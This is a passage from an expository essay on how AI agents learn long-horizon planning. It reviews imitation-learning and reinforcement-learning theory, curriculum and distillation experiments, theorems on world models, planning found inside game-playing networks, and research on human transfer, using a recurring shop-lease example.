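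Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain imitation can also avoid the quadratic growth. Their main result assumes a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, use the same parameters at every step, and train with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving the expert's action a low probability. Language models already train with this loss. Under these conditions, the model's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only in proportion to H, and if the total reward has a fixed limit, the shortfall doesn't grow with H at all.

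Treating learning as a process of elimination shows why. If a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in 1 per cent of runs, the chance that it agrees with all of 1,000 demonstrations is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the learner will almost certainly rule it out. That chance shrinks with each demonstration, just as the chance of completing a long task shrinks with each step. The length of each run doesn't matter, because a single departure anywhere is enough to rule the policy out. The remaining policies depart from the expert in very few runs, and a departure can lose at most the whole reward.

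Foster and colleagues checked this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the reward on a fixed scale, the imitator's loss stayed the same or fell slightly as the horizon grew. Language generation gave a similar but less clear result. In theory, though, if the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless mistakes are recoverable.

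For leases, the first condition is the hardest to meet. If an owner turned down a site because of a conversation that nobody recorded, no policy given only the records can reproduce her choice. The policy then drifts because information is missing, and a longer task gives it more chances to drift.

### When length by itself costs little

In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal asked whether a long horizon in itself makes reinforcement learning harder. They proposed counting the rollouts a learner needs to get within ε of the best policy, and capping the total reward of each rollout at 1, whatever its length. Without the cap, a long task would look harder merely because there was more reward to lose. They conjectured that the number of rollouts must grow in proportion to the horizon H, since it grew at least that fast for every method then known.

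*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture for environments with a finite number of states (possible situations) and actions. The number of rollouts its algorithm needs grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. Later that year, *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) improved the bound to about SA/ε² for S states and A actions, when ε is small and logarithmic factors are ignored. This is close to the minimum for a problem in which decisions don't affect later ones. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) then removed H from the bound altogether, but the new bound grows with the ninth power of the number of states.

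These results are possible because a longer rollout also gives the agent more to learn from. Suppose an agent manages a vending machine with ten possible stock levels and chooses each day between three sizes of order, which makes 30 combinations. If it tries them equally often, it tries each one about 12 times in a year and about 120 times in ten years. Its lessons about a half-empty machine from the first week still apply in week 500. Wang and colleagues use this by piecing together recorded steps to simulate policies that the agent has never tried. With ε at 0.1, SA/ε² comes to 3,000 rollouts whether H is 100 or 10,000. But longer rollouts take more time, and 3,000 rollouts of a year each add up to 3,000 years of trading.

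Language-model agents don't benefit in the same way because their situations never repeat exactly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the usual formal description, in which an action is a token and the state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. Every action makes the sequence longer, so no state can occur twice in a rollout, and the number of possible states multiplies at each step. With just two options per decision, there are about a thousand possible histories after 10 decisions, a million after 20 and 10³⁰ after 100. The bounds hardly depend on the horizon H directly, but they do depend on the number of states S, which here grows exponentially with H.

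In the worst case, even a better algorithm can't stop learning from getting harder as the horizon grows. For example, suppose an agent sets the 20 switches on a lock, one per step, and the lock opens for only one combination and gives no sign of progress. The agent may need about a million attempts to open it, and each additional switch doubles that number.

Real tasks are rarely as bad as the lock, because different histories often lead to the same situation. If the shop's cash, stock, season and lease terms are enough to predict what happens next, the agent can ignore most of what it has read and written since January. A language model can learn to treat similar histories alike, and much of its pre-training helps with this. The theorems above assume the agent learns a separate entry for every state, so they don't cover this kind of generalization. How much harder a long horizon makes learning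 for such an agent depends on how well it picks out the details that matter, and nobody can work that out from the length of the task.

The effect of a longer horizon also depends on whether the environment stays the same. Zhang and colleagues note that if the rules can differ at every step, the reward lost during learning rises by a factor of √H, so the learner needs about H times as many rollouts. Foster and colleagues likewise find an extra factor of H when an imitator has to learn a separate policy for each step. In both cases, an agent can learn over a long horizon without much more data only if what it learns at one step is useful at others. The shop's leases don't come close to meeting this condition, but its stock orders do, since an order in March is much like one in May.

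## Can practice on short tasks teach long plans?

An agent can learn every action a long task requires from short tasks and still be unable to complete the long one. *Horizon generalization* means success on tasks longer than those in training, within the same domain. In one tightly controlled experiment, models trained without any long tasks showed almost no horizon generalization, but a small number of long examples helped a lot. In other work, building long tasks out of short ones and gradually lengthening them also helped a lot.

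### Short recipes and long ones

Developers train most language models on so much text that nobody can tell whether it included a similar long task. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch in an invented world. An agent receives a few items and a target, such as a "starquench vial", and combines items into intermediate products until it has made the target. Each combination is one step, and a run ends after 20 steps. The task doesn't include the recipes, so the agent has to know them from training. It also has to ignore two to four useless items in its inventory. The three domains use items from fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 to 13.

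Each model had eight attempts at every test task. The table gives the share of tasks it solved at least once.

| Training tasks | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93.12% | 0.83% | 0% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 93.75% | 51.88% | 1.25% |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91.25% | 47.29% | 11.46% |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.54% | 90.00% | 78.54% |

The 5 per cent shares are fractions of the middle or long tasks available, not of all the training tasks. By the paper's counts, about 2,070 middle tasks among some 300,000 short ones were enough to raise success on middle tasks from almost zero to half. The 5 per cent share of long tasks was about 855 tasks.

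The counts imply that every recipe appears somewhere in the short tasks as a one-step job, so missing recipes don't explain why the model trained only on those tasks failed. It had also practised linking as many as five recipes in a row, yet it almost never managed six to eight. Similarly, a model trained on all the short and middle tasks succeeded in 88 per cent of its attempts at middle tasks but solved fewer than 3 per cent of the long ones even once.

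This abrupt limit may be due more to length than to planning. Longer tasks involve a longer history of earlier steps and longer written reasoning, and a model with only 100 million parameters may do badly on any text longer than it has trained on. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The exact percentages may also be unreliable. When the researchers added 5 per cent of the long tasks to the full set of short and middle ones, success per attempt on middle tasks fell from 88 to 42 per cent. With half of the long tasks, it was back at 88. A few hundred long tasks are unlikely to have caused such a large drop. It more likely came from chance variation, which may be large between training runs of this kind, and the paper gives no figures for repeated runs.

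### What the demonstrations contain

These models learned by imitation, so Men and colleagues could vary the examples. They trained one version on only the correct action at each turn. For another, they preceded each action with reasoning that works backwards from the target. The reasoning gives the recipe for the target, lists the missing ingredients, gives the recipes for those, and ends with a combination that the agent can make now. This reasoning is a written world model because it includes predictions of what each combination will produce.

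Writing out the predictions raised success per attempt from 89.5 to 98.9 per cent on short tasks, by 39 percentage points on medium-length tasks and by 46 on long ones. The model that gave only actions learned faster at first but levelled off lower. It wrote about 30 tokens per turn, compared with 223 for the model that wrote predictions, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the predictions.

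The researchers then mixed in flawed demonstrations. Four templates set out sound reasoning in different words, while others skipped the reasoning and picked the wrong items. A model given only the sound templates averaged 79 per cent success across the three lengths. The average fell to 26 per cent with equal numbers of sound and flawed templates, and to 15 per cent with twice as many flawed ones. The effect was greatest on long tasks, where success was below 1 per cent with the first mixture and zero with the second.

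Men and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over a run. The 20-step limit probably makes it worse, since a wrong combination can yield nothing and still use up a step. A three-step task leaves room for 17 wasted steps, but a twelve-step task leaves room for only eight.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Further training can repair some of this damage. One method is on-policy distillation, which reduces the total difference between the student's token probabilities and the teacher's over the student's own rollouts:

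L = E[ Σₖ Σₜ D(pₖₜ ‖ qₖₜ) ], where D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here k counts the turns in a rollout and t counts the tokens within a turn. The student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token are p and q, and v runs over the possible tokens. E is the average over the student's own rollouts. D, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when p and q are equal. If the student gives 80 per cent to a wrong ingredient and 20 per cent to the right one, and the teacher gives them 10 and 90 per cent, D is about 1.36 using natural logarithms.

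The student gets this correction on every token, even if the run fails. At 223 tokens per turn, a ten-turn run gives it more than 2,000 corrections, whereas GRPO gives it a single score for the whole run.

But the teacher must be able to complete the task even from the awkward positions a weaker student gets into. Men and colleagues made ideal teachers by training them on every task, apparently including the test tasks, and these teachers solved every task.

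To compare the two methods, the researchers took three models from the experiment with flawed demonstrations and trained them further on alchemy tasks only. The table gives success per attempt, averaged over all three lengths and domains.

| Earlier demonstrations | Before | GRPO, short tasks | GRPO, long tasks | Distillation, short tasks | Distillation, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 79% | 79% | 79% | 78% | 78% |
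| Half flawed | 26% | 36% | 38% | 43% | 41% |
| Two-thirds flawed | 15% | 23% | 14% | 34% | 34% |

Neither GRPO nor distillation helped the model trained only on sound demonstrations, but both helped when half the demonstrations were flawed. When two-thirds were flawed, GRPO still worked on short tasks but failed on long ones, because it had almost no successes to compare with failures. Distillation worked on both short and long tasks.

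GRPO's one advantage is that it left the model with more varied behaviour in the half-flawed case, so the model solved 53 to 55 per cent of tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 46 to 48 per cent after distillation. The more varied model may be more useful if an agent can make several attempts and check the results.

### Patterns and knowledge

Men and colleagues explain these results by separating *planning patterns* from *planning knowledge*. A pattern is the outline of the reasoning, such as naming the goal, recalling a recipe and checking the inventory before acting. Knowledge is the recipes themselves. The researchers express the difference as mutual information, which is how much learning the task T reduces one's uncertainty about something else. For knowledge K,

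I(T; K) = H(K) − H(K | T)

where H(K) is the uncertainty about K beforehand and H(K | T) is what remains once the task is known. If every task calls for the same pattern, knowing the task says nothing about the pattern, and the mutual information is zero. If the task singles out one of 160 equally likely recipes, it is about 7.3 bits.

Corrections to a shared pattern therefore push the model in much the same direction on every task and add up, while a correction to a recipe helps only when that recipe comes up again. Men and colleagues conclude that further training of either kind can select a good pattern, but developers should teach new facts by imitation. They argue for this difference in mutual information but don't measure it.

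Their best evidence is an experiment with two sets of recipes for the same products. For example, wool comes from water, grass seed and a lamb in one set, and from water, cotton seed and spinning in the other. A student that knew one set learned from a teacher that solved every task using the other. The student's success rate per attempt on middle alchemy tasks, the ones used for training, fell from 13 to 6 per cent. With a teacher that shared the student's recipes, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

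In the two domains without further training, success on middle tasks rose even with the mismatched teacher, from 10 to 27 per cent in farming and from 5 to 21 per cent in electronics. The student seems to have learned the teacher's pattern while losing some of its own recipes. Its performance improved early in training and collapsed later, which fits this account. A developer who distils a planner from a capable teacher could damage the student's sound knowledge in the same way if the teacher uses a different but equally valid method.

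### Several teachers in turn

Developers of large models often train specialists in separate domains and then distil them into one student. Men and colleagues tested this with three teachers, each perfect in its own domain and useless in the other two. The student learned from the alchemy teacher first, then the farming teacher, then the electronics teacher.

In one version, the alchemy teacher alone raised the student's success on middle farming tasks from 35 to 53 per cent, although that teacher could not solve any farming tasks. Most of the benefit came from this first teacher. The average across all tasks rose from 43 to 57 per cent after alchemy and to 58 after farming, then fell to 54 after electronics. The student gradually came to use a pattern that all three teachers shared. But a pattern missing from the student's farming demonstrations didn't appear in farming, even when the alchemy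 teacher had made it more common in alchemy.

This may be an unusually easy case of transfer. The three domains have the same number of tasks at every length and the same average number of ingredients at every level, which suggests they are one network of recipes with three sets of names.

The result also depends on having a template that works in every domain. In another test, one template in each domain led to a wrong action despite correct reasoning, while a fourth template was safe in all three domains. The student settled on the safe template and finished with about 90 per cent success on short tasks in every domain. When the researchers removed the safe template, the student could not find one that worked in all three. After training with the last teacher, its success on short alchemy tasks fell from 90 to 16 per cent.

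### Long problems made from short ones

If a model lacks long examples, a developer can sometimes build them from short ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, chained word problems from GSM8K. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that answer, a girl works out that she still needs $5 to buy it, and a man writes letters of that many pages to two friends twice a week. The model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (1,040). It earns a reward only if this final answer is correct, and an early mistake usually makes it wrong.

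Motwani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model from 2024 with a variant of GRPO. They trained it on single problems for 200 steps, then on chains of two problems for another 200, and so on up to chains of five. The comparison models in the table used the same amount of compute.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% |
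| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One to five in turn | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Practice on single problems made the model better at single problems and did almost nothing for chains. The untrained model's results help to explain this. If errors were independent, as in the 0.99^H calculation, a model that solves 82.8 per cent of single problems would solve 68.5 per cent of pairs, but it solved only 35. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a factor for position in the chain:

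sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the probability that the model gets everything right up to problem j, and p is the probability that it solves a problem on its own. The factor σⱼ, between 0 and 1, accounts for whatever else the model needs at that position, such as carrying the correct number forward. For the second problem, σ is about 0.51 before training and 0.79 after the full curriculum. Part of the shortfall from 1 may be unrelated to length, because the chaining also puts unfamiliar numbers into the problems.

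Sinha and colleagues found that a model without written reasoning can also make more errors after seeing its own earlier mistakes. Practice on single steps can't correct this, since a one-step run has no earlier mistakes. Perfect demonstrations don't help much either. In one of their tests, Men and colleagues found that hardly any successful run contained a wrong step, so the models rarely recovered from an error. They recommend adding examples that begin just after a mistake.

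Unlike the recipe models, the model in Motwani and colleagues' experiment improved at lengths it had not yet practised. Training on chains of up to three raised its success on chains of four from 6.7 to 15.6 per cent, probably because it had learned from ordinary text and could already solve a few chains of four before this training.

Their theoretical analysis explains why the order of lengths matters. When only the final answer is scored, the useful signal in a batch of rollouts is proportional to the success rate. If each of ten steps goes right half the time, only one rollout in 1,024 succeeds. But if the agent has already learned to get each of the first nine steps right 93 per cent of the time, about half of all rollouts reach the tenth step without an error, and the score depends mostly on that step. The number of rollouts needed for a useful update then grows linearly with the number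 of steps instead of exponentially. The analysis assumes that the agent masters each length before moving on and doesn't forget it. In the experiment, however, the model moved on to chains of three while it was still failing 44 per cent of chains of two.

The trained model also improved on some benchmarks it had not practised. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its score rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, a gain of between one and two problems. A model given ordinary training on single problems scored 6.9 per cent. On propositional logic, the score rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.4. Two other scores fell slightly, from 3.7 to 2.6 per cent in geometry and from 76.2 to 74.9 per cent in a puzzle based on the Game of Life.

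Motwani and colleagues say the curriculum taught the model new abilities rather than merely bringing out existing ones. On chains of six to eight problems, the trained model still did better than the original when each had 128 attempts. Men and colleagues doubt that repeated attempts reveal what a model can do on long tasks. One of their models never solved a long task in eight attempts, but after distillation on short tasks it solved 8 per cent of the long tasks at least once. They think the model already had the ability but seldom showed it. Even 128 attempts can fail to reveal such an ability, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in 128.

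Motwani and colleagues also claim that more computing can make up for a shortage of long examples. When trained on 100 examples of each length from one to four, the model solved 16.6 per cent of chains of four problems. In another run, with 200 single problems but only 25 chains of four, it solved 15.5 per cent, though training took 32 per cent more tokens. Training on single problems alone had not changed success on chains of four, so extra computing seems to replace only some of the long examples.

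A chain lists its problems in order, so the model never has to decide what to do next. The method therefore teaches a model to carry out a long plan reliably, but the results are weaker evidence of whether it can make one.

### Starting near the end

Another way to keep practice short is to begin near the end of a long task. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of successful runs to set the agent's starting points. The agent first practises from a point just before the finish. Once it succeeds often enough (60 per cent of the time in one environment and 78 per cent in the other), the starting point moves back three actions. This continues until the agent can do most of the training tasks from the beginning.

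The runs get longer, but the unfamiliar part stays short. At each stage, the agent needs only a few new actions to reach a situation that it can already handle. Du and colleagues call the set of these situations the agent's *capability region*,

C = { c : p(c) ≥ η }

where p(c) is the probability that the agent completes the task from situation c, and η is the required success rate.

Practising along recorded runs also narrows the agent's behaviour. Late in this stage, eight attempts from the same point led to only 2.2 different situations on average. The researchers therefore added a forward stage, in which the agent starts at the beginning and practises from situations it has reached itself. Early in the forward stage, the average rose to 6.7. In both stages, they scored the opening actions by how often the agent succeeded from the situation those actions led to, and scored the remaining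 actions separately.

They tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 turns, and WebShop, a simulated online shop with up to 15. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 96 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 83 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 78 and 66 per cent for GRPO. The GRPO figures come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. The ALFWorld test also used kinds of tasks the agent had seen in training.

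In the study's comparison of what each part contributes, a smaller model reached 69 per cent on WebShop with the backward stage alone, 75 with the forward stage added, and 80 with separate scores for the two parts of each run.

This method needs a completed run of the long task and a way to start the agent partway through it. A simulated shop could provide both. The agent would first practise December at the better site, then November and December, and would reach the lease decision last. By then, it would have months of practice at running the larger shop and none at running the old one. It would favour signing partly because it had learned to handle what follows. The forward stage should reduce this bias if the agent sometimes turns the lease down and practises running the old shop.

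### When short practice is enough

The most favourable result for short practice comes from the recipe models trained on both sound and flawed demonstrations. When half the demonstrations were flawed, the model succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts at long tasks. Distillation on short alchemy tasks alone raised that rate to 12 per cent and, averaged over all task lengths, worked as well as distillation on long tasks. The model had already seen how to carry out long tasks, so it mainly had to learn to stop skipping the reasoning, which it could do on tasks of any length.

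A large language model is trained on text about many long projects, so it probably starts from a better position than a small model trained only on short recipes. Men and colleagues' experiments can't show how much better. Their models were tiny, no plan had more than 13 steps, the recipes never changed, and neither luck nor competitors affected the result.

In the shop, short practice should work well for recurring jobs whose effects appear soon. A developer could train the agent on thousands of simulated months, each scored by its profit, and much of what it learned about stock and schedules would apply all year. But it would also learn to turn down the lease, because the higher rent is due within the month and most of the extra customers come later. Training on more months would only make it repeat that mistake more consistently. Joining twelve months and scoring the whole year would remove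 the bias, but the agent would again get only one score a year.

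## What could a general planning capacity be, apart from knowledge of a domain?

An agent that plans well in one domain may have a skill that would work elsewhere, or it may simply know the domain. Telling the two apart requires defining the skill. It could be a search procedure that finds good plans in any world model it receives. It could be a set of habits, such as setting subgoals, keeping track of the current state and checking results, which Men and colleagues would call planning patterns. Or it could be an ability to learn new domains quickly.

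Each of these would need a different experiment. To test for a search procedure, a researcher can give the agent the complete rules of an invented domain, where prior knowledge can't help, and see whether it finds plans that need many steps. Corrêa and colleagues came close to this when they replaced the names in their puzzles with random strings. To test for habits, the researcher has to track the agent's behavior as well as its score. If training on long software projects makes an agent check its accounts more often in the shop, and blocking those checks removes the gain in profit, then a habit has transferred. A fast learner may do badly at first in a new domain, so to test for fast learning the researcher has to measure how many attempts the agent needs to become good.

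Any of the three explanations could account for a high score on an unfamiliar task, and so could descriptions of a similar task in the agent's pre-training data.

### One program, many puzzles

Classical planners are the clearest example of a search procedure that works on any model. These programs read problems written in a formal language, usually PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language, from 1998). A person lists the possible actions in the domain, along with each action's conditions and effects. In a shop, restocking a shelf might require goods in the storeroom and an employee on shift, and its effect would be to move the goods to the shelf. The person also writes down the starting state and the goal, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that connects them. Many planners guide this search by estimating the distance to the goal. They compute the estimate from the description,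 not from experience, by solving an easier version of the problem, for instance one in which no action ever undoes anything.

The conventional planner in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison used the same program for all eight kinds of puzzle. Such a planner accepts any problem written in its version of the planning language, though it may run out of time or memory on a hard one. But someone must first describe the domain, and for the lease, writing that description is most of the work. It would have to state how many passers-by become customers at each site and how rivals respond. Given that information, comparing the two sites is a fairly small calculation.

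*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, a LessWrong essay, treats general intelligence as a planning algorithm of this kind, one that can use any mathematical object as its model. The agent also needs a way to construct such objects to describe new environments. The essay argues that an agent either has this capacity or lacks it, just as a machine either can or can't carry out every possible computation. A reader objected that computers passed that threshold decades ago. Classical planners support this objection, because they show that a general search algorithm is easier to obtain than the model it searches. Since models can be more or less accurate, there is little reason to expect the whole capacity to be all or nothing.

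Two older systems from DeepMind show how much of a planner's strength can come from knowledge of its domain. AlphaZero (2017) received the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned by playing against itself. MuZero (2019) learned its own world model instead of receiving the rules, and also played Atari video games. Both used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The learning algorithm was general enough to work essentially unchanged in every board game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so each planner could play only one game. The network suggests which moves are worth considering and estimates who is winning. With an untrained network, the chess program would still have its search procedure but would lose almost all of its skill.

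### What success at many goals implies

An agent can also learn a world model that nobody built into it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. Depth differs from horizon because a single subgoal may take many actions. The failure rate δ is measured against the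 best possible policy, so at δ = 0.1 the agent reaches every goal up to depth n at least 90 per cent as often as that policy would.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that a researcher can recover from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The researcher recovers the estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a supplier delivers on time with probability P, and the agent has to place 100 orders. With its first action, the agent chooses whether to aim for at most k orders arriving on time or for more than k. A capable agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching near k = 100P. If it switches at about 80, its policy contains the information that about 80 per cent of deliveries arrive on time, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a table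 of probabilities. Increasing the number of orders makes the goal deeper and allows a more precise estimate.

For an event with a true probability of 50 per cent, the formula limits the error as follows.

| Goal depth | Error at δ = 0.1 | Error at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 points | no useful limit |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 22 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 7.1 points |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy at depth 1,001 must therefore have about as good a model as one that does nine-tenths as well at depth 101. At depth 1, the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. An agent trained on immediate results can therefore become perfect at achieving them without learning a world model.

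The agent can also fail to learn about rare events. When δ is 0.1, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 1.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 1 per cent, so the agent might treat a 1-in-100 disaster as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The models inferred from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

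A planner with an accurate model of an environment can work out a good policy for any goal in it, including goals it has never practised. But the model describes only that environment's rules, so a perfect model of chess would not help an agent predict rents. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new domain requires more knowledge than reaching new goals in an old one. Suppose a shop and the café across the road are always busy at the same times. An agent can plan with this pattern as long as nothing changes. If the café closes, the agent can predict how busy the shop will be only if it knows whether the café was bringing customers to the shop or the other way round.

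The theorem also proves only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem doesn't cover the lease, because a bankrupt shop can't return to the state it was in before signing.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the other assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state. For agents that act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives a looser estimate.

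Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent can meet the theorem's requirement at great depth. They prove that if an agent is imperfect and chooses by the current state alone, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, some goal is deep enough to make the agent fail more often than that. The 0.99^H calculation suggests why, since a small shortfall at one subgoal compounds when a goal repeats that subgoal many times. Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. An agent may predict the results of stock orders well and the results of leases badly, and its plans are reliable as long as they depend only on what it predicts well. But their test compares the agent's implied estimate with the true probability, so it works only where the tester already knows that probability.

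All these results concern an environment the agent has already learned. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that has to work out which of several domains it is in, as a fast learner must. Suppose the shop may be in a seaside resort, where trade collapses in October, or in a suburb, where it doesn't. At the end of September, the stock and the bank balance look the same in both places, but the agent should order less at the resort. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent can do nearly as well as possible in both places only if its memory at that moment differs between them, so it must have kept some clue from earlier weeks.

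Suppose every good policy reaches this decision, a wrong order costs $1,000, and the agent falls at most $100 short of the best result in either place. If discounting is negligible, the distributions of what it remembers in the two places can overlap by at most 20 per cent. With heavy discounting this limit disappears, because a mistake in September hardly changes the total value calculated at the start of the year. A researcher could use this result to test for fast learning by checking how soon an agent's memory separates two domains that call for different actions. The result doesn't explain how the agent learns which clues to keep.

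### Plans inside a game-playing network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its developers had given it neither a world model nor a search algorithm. Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

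The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the classifiers predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, its plans improved.

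Bush and colleagues tested whether these plans affected what the agent did by altering them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity to represent the long route as the plan. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route in 99 per cent of attempts when moving itself and 81 per cent when pushing a box. Random changes of similar size had this effect in 28 and 4 per cent of attempts, respectively. This is much stronger evidence of planning than a high score, which an agent could also get from a large collection of rules of thumb.

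A similar network built its search procedure from Sokoban's own moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) found parts of its memory that each represent movement in one direction. Learned weights extend a path one square at a time. When the path reaches a wall, a negative signal travels back and erases the last few steps so that another route can form. Repeatedly erasing what these parts had stored reduced the solve rate by 58 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the other parts.

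The network does search, but its search procedure can't be separated from its knowledge of the game. Unlike a classical planner, it can't read a new domain file. It had trained on 10 by 10 boards and had trouble even with larger boards of the same game. To get it to solve a 40 by 40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 so that longer paths would stay intact.

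Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. So training can produce planners in more than one game, much as DeepMind's methods did. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### How far human planning carries over

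People plan weddings, careers and wars, so they seem to have some ability that isn't tied to one domain. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on how they do it. Most researchers model human planning as a search through a tree of possible actions. The tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so people drop unpromising branches early and divide the task into parts. In one model, they search a few steps ahead and then rely on habit to judge the positions they reach, using values learned from experience.

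If this model is right, a general search procedure can't replace knowledge of the domain. A planner that can't search all the way to December has to judge how good the shop's position will be in March, and this judgement comes from experience with shops.

Board games illustrate both parts. Four-in-a-row, played on a four-by-nine board, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025). In 2023 van Opheusden and colleagues reported that people look further ahead in this game as they gain expertise. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), a model fitted to people who had played for hours searches about five moves deep, but people rely on much shallower simulation when a game is new to them. The extra depth seems to come with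 practice at a particular game, and people don't bring all of it to the next one.

Chess players' lookahead also depends on memory. According to the template theory described in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025), players store typical arrangements of pieces and the moves that usually go with them. These memories don't help with planning something unrelated to chess, such as a wedding.

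Psychologists distinguish near transfer, such as from geometry to calculus, from far transfer between loosely related domains, such as from chess to mathematics. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) traces the usual explanation of transfer to Thorndike and Woodworth, who held that it depends on how many features two domains share, which implies that far transfer should be rare.

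Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of many studies on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training. On average, the training had small to moderate effects on other cognitive and academic skills, but the effects were smaller in better experiments. In those experiments, the comparison group also did a new activity, which controls for the excitement and attention that come with any new programme. *Cognitive Training* (2022), a later review by the same psychologists, puts the far-transfer effect close to zero in such experiments for working memory, music and video games. There are too few good studies of chess to be sure, but the existing ones also suggest no far transfer.

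Even near transfer can be hard to interpret. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) notes that people may do better on a task similar to the one they trained on because they learned a strategy that works for both, or because the underlying skill improved. Tests of AI agents have the same problem.

People who do well on planning tests also tend to do well on tests of general intelligence. In the Tower of London, for example, a planning test, people move beads between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. But nearly all mental tests correlate to some extent. A shared planning ability could explain the correlation, or a good working memory that helps with both tests. The correlation also doesn't imply that practising one test would improve performance on the other.

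The transfer studies are evidence against the idea that practice in one domain makes people better planners everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the existence of a general planning capacity, because the participants already had years of experience planning their daily lives, and perhaps an inherited ability too, so a few months of chess may have added little. Pre-training may likewise have already given a language model this capacity, or the model may still have a lot to gain from its first long tasks.

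### Reaching a job that nobody can practise

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted two ways AI systems could become good at many tasks. Developers can optimize a system for each task separately, or they can build one that understands new tasks with little specific training because it generalizes from others. He argued that there is far too little data to train an AI directly on a job such as chief executive, so an AI that does the job well would have to generalize from tasks where experience is easier to get.

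Scarce data is a good reason to think direct training won't work, but it doesn't show that generalization will. Barak and Edelman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same scarcity. The best evidence for Ngo's view is Patel's point that people learn to run businesses after very few attempts.

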